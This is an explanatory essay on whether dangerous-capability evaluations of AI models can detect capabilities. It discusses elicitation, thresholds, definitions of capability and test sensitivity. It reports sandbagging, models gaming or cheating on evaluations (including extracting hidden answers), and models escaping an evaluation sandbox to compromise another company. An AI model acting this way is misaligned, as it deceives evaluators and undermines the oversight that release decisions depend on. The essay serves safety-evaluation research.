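# Would a dangerous-capability evaluation detect the capability if the model had it?

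## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and what their negative results are used for

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, once connected to other software, carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers run evaluations before release, as do outside bodies such as METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models handle long and difficult tasks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers use the results to decide who gets access to a model and with what restrictions.

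The result is often negative, meaning that the model performs below the level that evaluators treat as showing the capability. A negative result is good news if the model lacks the capability, but it is no evidence of that if the test would have missed the capability.

### From a threat to a score

Evaluators start from a threat model, an account of who might cause which harm and by what steps. Carter Musheno's introduction for the Washington think tank CSIS, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, compares an actor's existing resources to a ladder, and the point at which the harm becomes feasible to a gate. An AI model can add rungs, but how much they matter depends on the rungs already in place. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does little for a person without centrifuges, but it might help a state that owns some a good deal. An evaluation therefore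 needs to specify an actor, an outcome and an obstacle that the model might remove, because a question like "Is it good at biology?" is too vague to test.

Evaluators can't have a model carry out the harmful act itself, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer or cheaper tasks that stand in for it. Developers describe these tasks in system cards, which they publish alongside a model to report on its testing and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists biology and chemistry tests that include open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, a troubleshooting benchmark, and a prediction task about the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells.

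An evaluation's result can depend on which proxy it uses. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants that found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Both tests address the same concern, but an evaluator who ran only the laboratory trial would have reported a negative result.

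The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators use prompting, tools or further training to bring out the best performance a model can give. Tool use means the model can run programs, search the web or operate a computer instead of only writing answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks.

Developers also train their models to decline harmful requests. A model that refuses a task can get the same zero score as one that is unable to do it, so evaluators often test a version with less of this refusal training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 includes results for such a "helpful-only" version on a test of running a simulated covert influence campaign.

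A worse problem is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability and so conceals its capability from evaluators. In February 2026, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6's evaluations for signs of sandbagging or refusal. The blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this method relies on a sandbagging model revealing what it is doing in its visible reasoning, and that nobody should count on models continuing to do so.

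People or software then have to score the attempts. ExploitGym is a public benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. An agent succeeds by reading a secret password it isn't authorised to access. Agents sometimes reach the password through a different flaw from the one in the task, so a further check decides whether the attack counts. In the results that Anthropic (2026) published on its Transparency Hub, the judge in that check is the same model that is being tested. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks in June, it reported that the measurement depended heavily on how it handled the scoring. This was despite OpenAI supplying both the final model and a "railfree" version, which is better access than many outside evaluators get.

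A score leads to a decision only when it is compared with a threshold, the level of capability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which take rare expertise and judgement to develop, and the company's reasoning about it depends on whether a model could substitute for that expertise. Thresholds also change, so "below the threshold" may mean something different from one year to the next. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research.

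### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

If a model breaks into a test network and an evaluator has checked how it did so, that is enough to show that the model can break into that network. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe this as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least this much. They argue that failures never establish an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled method of telling whether they have got the best out of a model.

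A high score needs to be checked because it can also come from cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. According to CSIS, they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in the process. If a model copies the solutions, its score doesn't show whether it can do the intended tasks. But the break-in was a cyberattack on a real company, and it demonstrated the capability better than the evaluation could have.

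A failure has more possible explanations than a success. A model can get the same failing score because it lacks the capability, because the elicitation was too weak to bring it out, because the proxy task left out something that makes the real task easier, or because the scorer marked a good attempt as a bad one.

The best-known example of weak elicitation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the model at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of vulnerability. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work and lets it use tools. Barnett and Thiergart report that with this scaffold it exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The initial 5% had understated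 what the model could do by a factor of fourteen.

Barnett and Thiergart also point out that language models can learn skills from material in their input while they work. A model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might therefore look safe but learn the missing skills while attempting the task. Testing each component separately would give little warning of this.

Similar arguments arise over current models. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's explanation was partly that the model wasted effort on checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. thezvi did not accept this as a limit on the model. He argued that a sensible user would not let it idle for eight hours of an expensive 24-hour study and then give up, but would step in, fix the instructions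 and try again. Both sides accept that Opus 5 failed, but they disagree about which of the explanations above is right, and the failure alone is not enough to decide.

Negative results still have some value. Barnett and Thiergart claim only that a failure does not "on its own" provide strong evidence of absence, and a failure after weeks of skilled effort surely counts for more than a failure after one careless prompt. They also concede that if the worry is criminals using a model, evaluators don't have to find everything it could do. They only have to be better than the criminals at drawing out its capabilities, and they may have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to fine-tune. Those advantages last only while nobody steals the model. They may also be too small against a government with its own specialists, and they don't help if a model acts on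 its own and uses abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out.

### What developers rest on negative results

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities, and gives two grounds for the negative result. First, across the company's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Second, in expert red teaming, specialists tried to put the model to the dangerous use and recorded where it helped and where it failed. Anthropic reports that the model struggled to produce genuinely new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it relied on the abstracts of papers, and made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

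These observations are relevant and more informative than a bare score, but each describes how the model failed when it was used in a particular way. For instance, the model might rely less on abstracts if a user gave it the full papers. It also might not, and its ideas might stay weak whatever anyone tried. The verdict is based on the assumption that the experts got results reasonably close to the best a determined team could get.

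The margin also appears thin. In June, Anthropic said the same judgement was much less clear for Claude Mythos 5 than for previous models, and it thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic also relies on a negative result for one model when it judges weaker ones. It reasons that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests, that Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds, and that Sonnet 5.5 therefore does not reach them either. It gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that followed in October, only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons, with no expert or participant studies, because Haiku 5.5 is not among the most advanced models. The inference from stronger to weaker models is sound if the result for the stronger model is right and if the ranking holds for the skills that matter. The second condition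 mostly looks plausible, though Haiku 5.5 beat both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of one test, predicting the properties of RNA sequences.

Opus 5.5 has broad biological safeguards that also restrict research that could be used for good or harm, while Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have narrower ones. If the evaluators have underestimated what Sonnet and Haiku can do, the public has access to capabilities that Anthropic would have wanted to restrict.

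OpenAI also generally treats the safety results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model with more parallel computation when it answers. It tests the Pro version separately where it judges that the extra computation could materially change the risk. That exception seems right, given what better scaffolding did for GPT-4 Turbo.

Anthropic's negative result for the automation of AI research includes a score from an internal test of real engineering problems that its staff had solved. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85%. Anthropic also sees no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress that it could attribute to AI, and says outside testing by METR was consistent with its assessment.

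METR's evaluation was useful but rather limited. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It called the evaluation preliminary and wrote that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR's agreement is therefore a second opinion on the general picture. The 29-point gap is still reassuring, more so than anything in the biological case, if better elicitation would not close it and 85% is the right threshold.

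The claim about cyberattacks is looser. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the system card, and Anthropic writes that it sees "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities. This is reassuring only to the extent that the tests would have detected that ability if the model had it.

### When a developer cannot rule the capability out

Developers do not always rely on a negative result. Under precautionary classification, a developer applies the safeguards for a threshold because it cannot rule the capability out, even though no test has established it. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes an early case. Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, had experts red-team it, and tested it on many virology tasks. It still could not rule out the level of help that its policy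 called ASL-3, so it released the model with the matching safeguards.

CB-1 still works this way. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes that threshold, and that it had "conservatively" treated earlier models as passing it. The "yes" to CB-1 for Opus 5.5 is therefore a precaution, and only the "no" to CB-2 is a claim that the model lacks a capability.

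OpenAI took the same approach with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, over biological and chemical risks, and with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, over cyberattacks. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its framework, for cyber capability. In September it classified Astra as Critical. If OpenAI had taken the lack of proof in August to mean that Astra was below Critical, it would have had to reverse that conclusion within a month.

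A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution does not have to show that its tests would have caught the capability. But those safeguards also hinder people with good reasons for asking, including biologists and security researchers. No developer will apply the strictest safeguards to every model forever, so at some capability level it has to say that the model lacks the capability, and that claim depends on the evaluation.

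The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers how developers should elicit a model's capabilities in evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant provision, Appendix 3.2, as requiring signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools, prompt engineering and changes to the amount of computation a model may spend on a task. The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission could start to enforce for these models on 2 August 2026.

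The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and the context in which people will use the model, so that results hold outside the test. The Future of Life Institute notes that developers already report some such measures, including flexible limits on the length of a model's work in cyber evaluations and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

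All of this should make evaluations better, but a developer could do everything on that list and still not know how often its evaluation comes out positive on models that have the capability. Experts who worked with Opus 5.5 found its ideas weak and its reading shallow, and Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2. The remaining question is whether the result would have been different if the model had the capability.

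## What it is for a model to have a capability

Whether an evaluation would have detected a capability depends on what counts as having it. Suppose a model fails a hacking test on Monday and passes it on Tuesday because somebody rewrote the prompt. One evaluator might conclude that the model could hack all along and that Monday's test missed it. Another might conclude that the model can hack only with Tuesday's prompt, in which case Monday's test was accurate. The two evaluators agree about how the model behaves with each prompt, but they reach different conclusions about whether Monday's test worked because they define the capability differently.

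### Success in the conditions tested

The easiest definition to apply ties a capability to the test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what an AI system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that most evaluations rest on a similar, unstated assumption that a model's capability is its average score on the questions. They trace the idea to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model of human exams, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. The errors average out to zero, so a long enough test gives a score close to the true one.

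With this definition, two evaluators who run the same protocol should reach the same answer. But it also makes the question of detection almost trivial, because if the capability is just a good average under this protocol, a model that fails lacks it, barring bad luck. The definition also implies that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't exploit most buffer overflows until the Naptime project wrote a better scaffold, and then became able to, though the model itself hadn't changed. Such a definition isn't much use to someone deciding whether to release a model, since attackers can write scaffolds too.

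Jo and Wilson object that a language model's errors aren't random. The wording of a question, the settings for generating text and the surrounding context can each push the score in a particular direction. If a format makes a model do badly on every question, a thousand more questions in that format will only make the wrong score more precise.

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) average over a range of prompts as well as questions, and require the result to hold under small changes in wording. This is an improvement, but evaluators still choose the range. The same researchers show how much performance that range can miss. They took a model that scored 8.0% on a mathematics benchmark and shifted its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a direction they had extracted from a larger model in the same family. The score rose to 20.1% with no further training.

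### Three requirements for a better definition

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin set out three things a definition of a capability should get right. They illustrate these with Kevin, a man who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

One requirement is reliability. If Kevin judges a single vase correctly, he may have guessed. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a model that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. It would eventually produce the right answer to anything, but it would be silly to say it can do everything.

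A definition should also separate competence from performance, a distinction that cognitive scientists take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is whatever inside a system explains its successes, and performance is what the system does on a particular occasion. Kevin may misjudge vases in a dark room without losing his expertise. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who performs well without competence by cheating and one who has competence but performs badly because of panic. According to that paper, researchers who study language models worry almost exclusively about the student who cheats. For dangerous-capability evaluations, the student who panics is at least as important. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model can't answer in the format a test requires but may still show the relevant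 competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

The remaining requirement is that the success isn't a coincidence. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised the labels, or because he sorts vases by their condition and the forgeries happen to be shabbier. Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple shortcuts, such as answering that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers.

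### Reliable success in some set of conditions

Harding and Sharadin think most people in machine learning use what they call the orthodox analysis, which holds that a model can do X if it reliably does X across a range of questions under at least one set of background conditions. They identify the model with its parameters and architecture, so the prompt, the scaffold and the text-generation settings all count as background conditions.

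This account explains the odd result about GPT-4 Turbo. The model could exploit the vulnerabilities all along, but it didn't do so under the early test's conditions. The account also fits Barnett and Thiergart's point that a model's failures don't set an upper bound on its capabilities, since nobody can try every set of conditions.

But the orthodox analysis is too broad, because some prompts contain the answer. If an evaluator writes the correct sum into every arithmetic question, a model that can only copy text will reliably give the right answer. A specialist could likewise paste a working cyberattack into the prompt, ask for it back, and wrongly conclude that the model can write cyberattacks. Evaluators who relied on this analysis would raise false alarms about any model that can repeat text.

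### Success when the output is directed at the task

Harding and Sharadin add a condition to rule such cases out. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries to. By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X. They don't claim that the model has intentions or a will.

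Under one proposed behavioural test, an output counts as directed at a task if it changes when the evaluator changes something relevant to the task and stays the same when the evaluator changes something irrelevant.

In their example, a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. Changing 23 to 24 is relevant, so a model that is adding should answer 58. Asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" is irrelevant, so the answer should stay at 57. If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the model still gives the right answer, but it also answers 57 when the first number is 24, so it isn't adding. If the instruction is to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may output 57 by chance, but the answer will probably change when the evaluator just replaces the plus sign with the word "plus".

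The table sets these cases beside one that is not in the paper, a model whose answers are always one too low.

| Case | 23 + 34 | 24 + 34 | 23 + 34, reworded | Directed at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds correctly | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes, and succeeds |
| Told to output 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Told to output a random number | 57 | perhaps 52 | perhaps 59 | No |
| Always one too low | 56 | 57 | 56 | Yes, but fails |

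An output can therefore be directed at a task and still be wrong, and a negative result must be based on failures of that kind. Harding and Sharadin base their evaluation protocol on this. Evaluators choose many questions and several sets of background conditions, run the model, and discard every output that fails a test for directedness that they fixed in advance. The model has the capability if and only if it reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs in at least one set of conditions.

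Ordinary scoring counts a refusal as a failure, while the protocol considers only the questions the model tries. If a model declines 80 of 100 questions and answers the other 20 correctly, its usual score is 20%, but under the protocol it succeeded on every question it tried. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin say that for most capabilities, training a model to decline harmful requests makes it try less often but doesn't change how well it does when it tries.

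Elicitation can help direct a model at the right task or raise its chance of success once it is trying. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps with the first, and getting the model to reason step by step helps with the second. An evaluator who has only dealt with refusals therefore still has to work on the second.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the behavioural test. A model that always answers one too low might be bad at arithmetic, or it might work out the correct sum and subtract one to look bad at it. Both versions react to the relevant change and ignore the irrelevant one, so an evaluator following the protocol keeps their answers and concludes that neither can add, missing the sandbagging version's ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone can't settle what best explains an output, and expect evaluators will sometimes have to examine the model's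 internals.

### A model that never tries

Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 questions in an evaluation, under every prompt that the evaluators can think of. The protocol discards all 1,000 outputs, so the evaluation should be treated as having no result. If a model had a capability whenever it never tried and failed, it would have every capability it never attempts to use. Concluding that the model lacks the capability because it never succeeded would treat refusal as evidence of inability, which is the mistake the protocol was meant to prevent.

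Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, a model trained so thoroughly that it would never try to produce hate speech, even under adversarial prompts. They are somewhat inclined to say that the training has removed the ability, although it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They offer an amendment that would give this verdict by requiring that there be something the model is reasonably likely to do that would typically result in success.

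The amendment fits how people ordinarily talk about abilities, but it's less suitable for safety decisions. Harding and Sharadin note that a little fine-tuning undoes refusal training. On their account the fine-tuned model is a new model, so the original can lack an ability that the fine-tuned one has. This distinction doesn't reduce the risk from theft, because a thief could fine-tune the original. They add that if very little fine-tuning is enough to produce the ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it, though fine-tuning can also teach a model something new.

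Most real cases are less extreme, but Harding and Sharadin warn that the fewer questions a model tries, the weaker the evidence. Evaluators should be wary of any claim about a capability when the model attempts only a very narrow range of questions. If it tries 20 questions out of 1,000 and gets 19 right, its success rate is 95%, but those 20 may have been the easiest. If it gets all 20 wrong, they may have been the hardest. In such cases, they again suggest looking inside the model.

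Instead of discarding outputs, evaluators could try to measure willingness and ability separately. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, treat a capability as a hidden quantity that explains and predicts success across tasks. In the standard model that they start from, the chance of success depends on the model's capability θ, the task's difficulty b and a number a for how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones:

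P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. On a logistic curve with slope a = 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time. More capability always raises the chance of success, but too much or too little of a propensity, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way, can lower it. For example, a reckless model and a timid one may both fail the same task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a range of propensity within which success is likely. They found that capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either alone.

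This seems better than throwing the data away. However, they measured propensities, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, on deliberately easy questions, so that any failure would reflect the model's tendencies. Dangerous-capability evaluations use hard questions, which a model could fail because it is unwilling or because it is unable, and it is much harder to tell which.

### Three figures for one model

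METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much the choice of definition can matter. METR tests models on a suite of software tasks and estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a full day.

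GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same runs. Under its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far outside the range the suite can measure reliably. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement.

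The 71-hour figure resembles the result of the discarding rule, though neither METR nor Harding and Sharadin draws the comparison. When a model copies a hidden answer, its output is directed at the score. An evaluator could check this by changing the task and leaving the old answer in place, since a model that copies would still submit it. A run in which the model copies the answer doesn't show whether it can do the task, so the protocol would drop that run. The 11.3-hour figure fits the definition tied to the test, because the rules are part of the conditions. The figure above 270 hours is close to the orthodox analysis, if success requires only passing the scorer.

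METR's filtering resembles the protocol's, but METR removed runs that broke the rules, while the protocol removes runs that aren't directed at the task. A model might use a forbidden tool in a genuine attempt to solve the problem, or follow every rule and barely attempt the task.

The 71-hour estimate also shows why the warning about narrow ranges matters. METR was right not to count the cheating runs as evidence, but discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the model's upper range. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate is compatible with almost anything above a day or two. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

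*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should help at the upper end of the scale, but evaluators still have to decide how to count attempts in which the model cheats.

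That decision will affect some models much more than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by the start-up Gray Swan, in which the rate at which models gamed the scoring system ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If evaluators discarded every such run, they would lose most of the evidence about Gemini 3.8 Flash but almost none about GPT-6.2 Astra.

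The right way to treat a run also depends on the capability in question. A run that reveals little about the intended task may still be good evidence of hacking ability, as with the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How reliable a harmful capability has to be

All of these definitions leave open how often a model must succeed, and 50% is only a convention. Harding and Sharadin note that the threshold depends on the capability. With hate speech, for example, people may be concerned if a model produces it in any situation.

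A company that uses a model to process invoices has to find and fix each mistake, so it needs a model that is right nearly every time. An attacker can often ignore the failures and keep the one attempt that worked. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a model gets four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves nine of the tasks at least once, but none of them all four times. The company couldn't rely on this model for any of the tasks, but an attacker could use it to do nine of them.

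The price of an attempt matters too. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that in all 12 attempts, the model broke into a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, at a median cost of $168 per attempt. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With a hypothetical model between the two that succeeded once in twenty attempts at the same price, an attacker could expect to pay about $3,400 for a break-in, and would have a 92% chance of at least one in 50 independent attempts. An evaluation with a 50% threshold would give a negative result for that model. Ruling out a success rate as low as 5% takes many more trials than ruling out a high one.

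Retrying after a failure isn't always easy. Failed attacks on a real network may alert the people defending it. In biology, an attempt can take weeks and use up scarce materials, and the person making it may not be able to tell a good protocol from a bad one. The success rate at which a model counts as having a capability should therefore be lowest where retrying is easy and success is obvious, as in much cybercrime.

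The non-coincidence requirement also fits harmful capabilities somewhat poorly. If a model recites a working recipe for a known weapon from its training data, it hasn't shown that it can design weapons, but the person who asked still has the recipe. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by recognising a narrower kind of ability. On their account, a model that has memorised its answers can do the task in any setting where it meets only questions it has seen before. This may be enough for Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons. For CB-2, which covers novel weapons, an evaluator would have good reason to discount a model's best answers if they turned out to be memorised.

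## What it means for an evaluation to be sensitive to a capability

A negative result supports the claim that a model lacks a capability only when the evaluation would have come out positive if that model had the capability. An evaluation that meets this condition has counterfactual sensitivity, "counterfactual" because the condition concerns a situation that may not be the real one. For example, an airport scanner that stays silent as a bag goes through meets the condition if a gun in that bag would have set the scanner off. If somebody forgot to switch the scanner on, its silence is no evidence about the bag.

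Philosophers, psychologists and statisticians have each developed a version of this condition. The versions are closely related, but an evaluation can meet one and fail another.

### Beliefs, tests and severe tests

In *Knowledge and Scepticism*, abridged from part of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, Nozick (1988) asks what a person needs besides a true belief to know something. Part of his answer is the condition "If p were not true, S would not believe that p", where S is the person and p is what the person believes. Philosophers now call this condition sensitivity, and Becker and Black trace it to work by Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman in the 1970s.

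To apply Nozick's sensitivity condition here, let p be "the model lacks the capability" and let S be an evaluator who believes whatever the evaluation shows. The evaluation is sensitive if, were p false, the result would be positive and S therefore wouldn't believe p. Nozick suggests, without committing himself to the details, that such a conditional concerns only the closest possible situations in which p is false, not more remote ones.

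Nozick considered requiring instead that the fact cause the belief. He decided this was a different condition, because a fact can cause a belief that something else would have produced anyway. The difference may be small, though. Barrington notes that Nozick saw "no great leap" from Goldman's causal theory of knowledge to his own.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defend the causal version for psychological tests in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, an intelligence test is valid if people really differ in intelligence and those differences cause differences in their scores.

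A test can be valid in this sense and still miss the capability. Suppose a cyber evaluation counts as positive at a score of 50% or higher, and gaining the capability would raise a model's score from 3% to 12%. The test is valid because the capability affects the score, but the result is negative either way. The evaluation lacks counterfactual sensitivity because its threshold is too high.

An evaluation can flag every model that has a capability without measuring the capability. Borsboom, in his doctoral thesis *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that the loudness of thunder may correlate perfectly with the intensity of lightning, but someone who measures the thunder isn't measuring the lightning. Similarly, a developer could screen models by how much computation was used to train them. If no model could have the capability without a great deal of computation, the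 screen would flag every capable model, even though it measured only computation. It would start to miss capable models once someone found a way to train them with less computation.

The statistical version comes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo's *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (2004). According to Mayo, a result is a good indication that an error is absent if the test did not detect the error but very probably would have if it existed. For an evaluator with a negative result, the relevant error is a capability that the evaluation missed.

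Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, give two requirements for a claim to pass a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well.

Severity comes in degrees, while Nozick's condition and Borsboom's validity either hold or don't. Severity also depends on the result. Suppose an evaluation has 20 tasks, 10 successes count as positive, and a capable model has a 60% chance of solving each task. That model would score above 9 about 87% of the time, and above 2 almost always. Scores of 9 and 2 are both negative results, but the claim that the model lacks the capability passes a far more severe test with a score of 2. Developers who report only that a model fell "below the threshold" leave out this difference.

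The calculation assumes that a capable model would try to complete the tasks. If it would deliberately fail most of them, a score of 2 is no more reassuring than a score of 9.

### Whether validity belongs to a test or to its interpretation

Many testing specialists would reject Borsboom's starting point because they don't think validity is a property of tests. Borsboom describes their view in order to attack it. In a widely cited 1989 account, Samuel Messick defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on test scores. Michael Kane similarly applied the word to the argument that justifies an interpretation of the scores. They reason that people decide what a test's scores mean, so validity must belong to the conclusions people draw from them.

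Borsboom answers with his own test, which only asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. That interpretation is valid, and he has evidence for it, but the test is not a valid measure of anything. He thinks the opposing view confuses validity, which a test has or lacks, with validation, the research people do to find out whether a test is valid.

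Borsboom seems right on this point, since how well a developer argues for an evaluation in a system card doesn't affect whether it would have caught a capability. But Messick and Kane's view is a useful reminder that the same score can support one conclusion and not another. A negative result on a biology test might support the claim that a model won't help a beginner who uses the public version, but not the claim that it would be harmless if a government stole it. Evaluators who call an evaluation sensitive therefore have to say what it is sensitive to.

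Borsboom's account also raises a problem for combined scores. In his example, researchers construct socioeconomic status from salary, neighbourhood and education. Socioeconomic status doesn't cause a person's salary, so he calls the combined score an index rather than a measurement. An overall "biology score" that averages quizzes, laboratory questions and predictions about proteins may also be an index. If so, evaluators have to ask whether each component detects a capability, because the question doesn't make sense for the average.

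### The detection rate and the model at hand

Evaluators can't watch what would have happened if this model had had the capability. What they may be able to estimate is the detection rate, the share of systems with the capability on which the evaluation comes out positive. In symbols,

s = P(positive | capable).

Suppose that 100 models have the capability. Ninety went through ordinary training, and ten went through training that happens to make them give up early on long tasks. The evaluation detects the capability in all ninety and in none of the ten, so s = 0.9. If the model being evaluated went through the second kind of training, its result would be negative whether or not it had the capability, so the 90% detection rate, though correct for the whole group, doesn't help interpret this model's result.

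Mayo and Spanos draw a similar distinction with a student who gets a very high mark on a hard exam. We could conclude that she knows the material because people who always infer this from such marks will rarely be wrong in the long run. Mayo and Spanos prefer to base the conclusion on what the mark indicates about this student. A developer deciding whether to release a model likewise needs evidence about that model, since the evaluation's good record with other models won't help if it misses a capability in this one.

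A detection rate can also change without any change to the evaluation. If eighty of the hundred capable models gave up early instead of ten, the same test's detection rate would be 20%. Borsboom objects to defining validity by correlation for the same reason. When rods are all the same length, a metre rule's readings don't correlate with length, because the length never varies, but the rule still measures every rod correctly.

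Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden also argue, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, that when a measurement model describes how people differ from one another, its causal claims don't apply to a single person. Causal conclusions about one person require a model of what goes on inside that person. Similarly, an evaluation might rank fifty AI models in the right order of ability without showing how one model's score would change if it gained the ability.

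Evaluators can address this by estimating s from models that are known to have the capability and resemble the one being tested. This helps if the models are alike in whatever affects detection, such as a tendency to give up early. But the more narrowly evaluators define the group, the fewer known capable models it contains. If the group is only the model being tested, they have no known cases from which to estimate s.

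### The probability of the capability after a negative result

Evaluators need a detection rate to say how much a negative result should change the estimated probability that the model has the capability. Let π be that probability before the evaluation, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the share of models without the capability that test positive.

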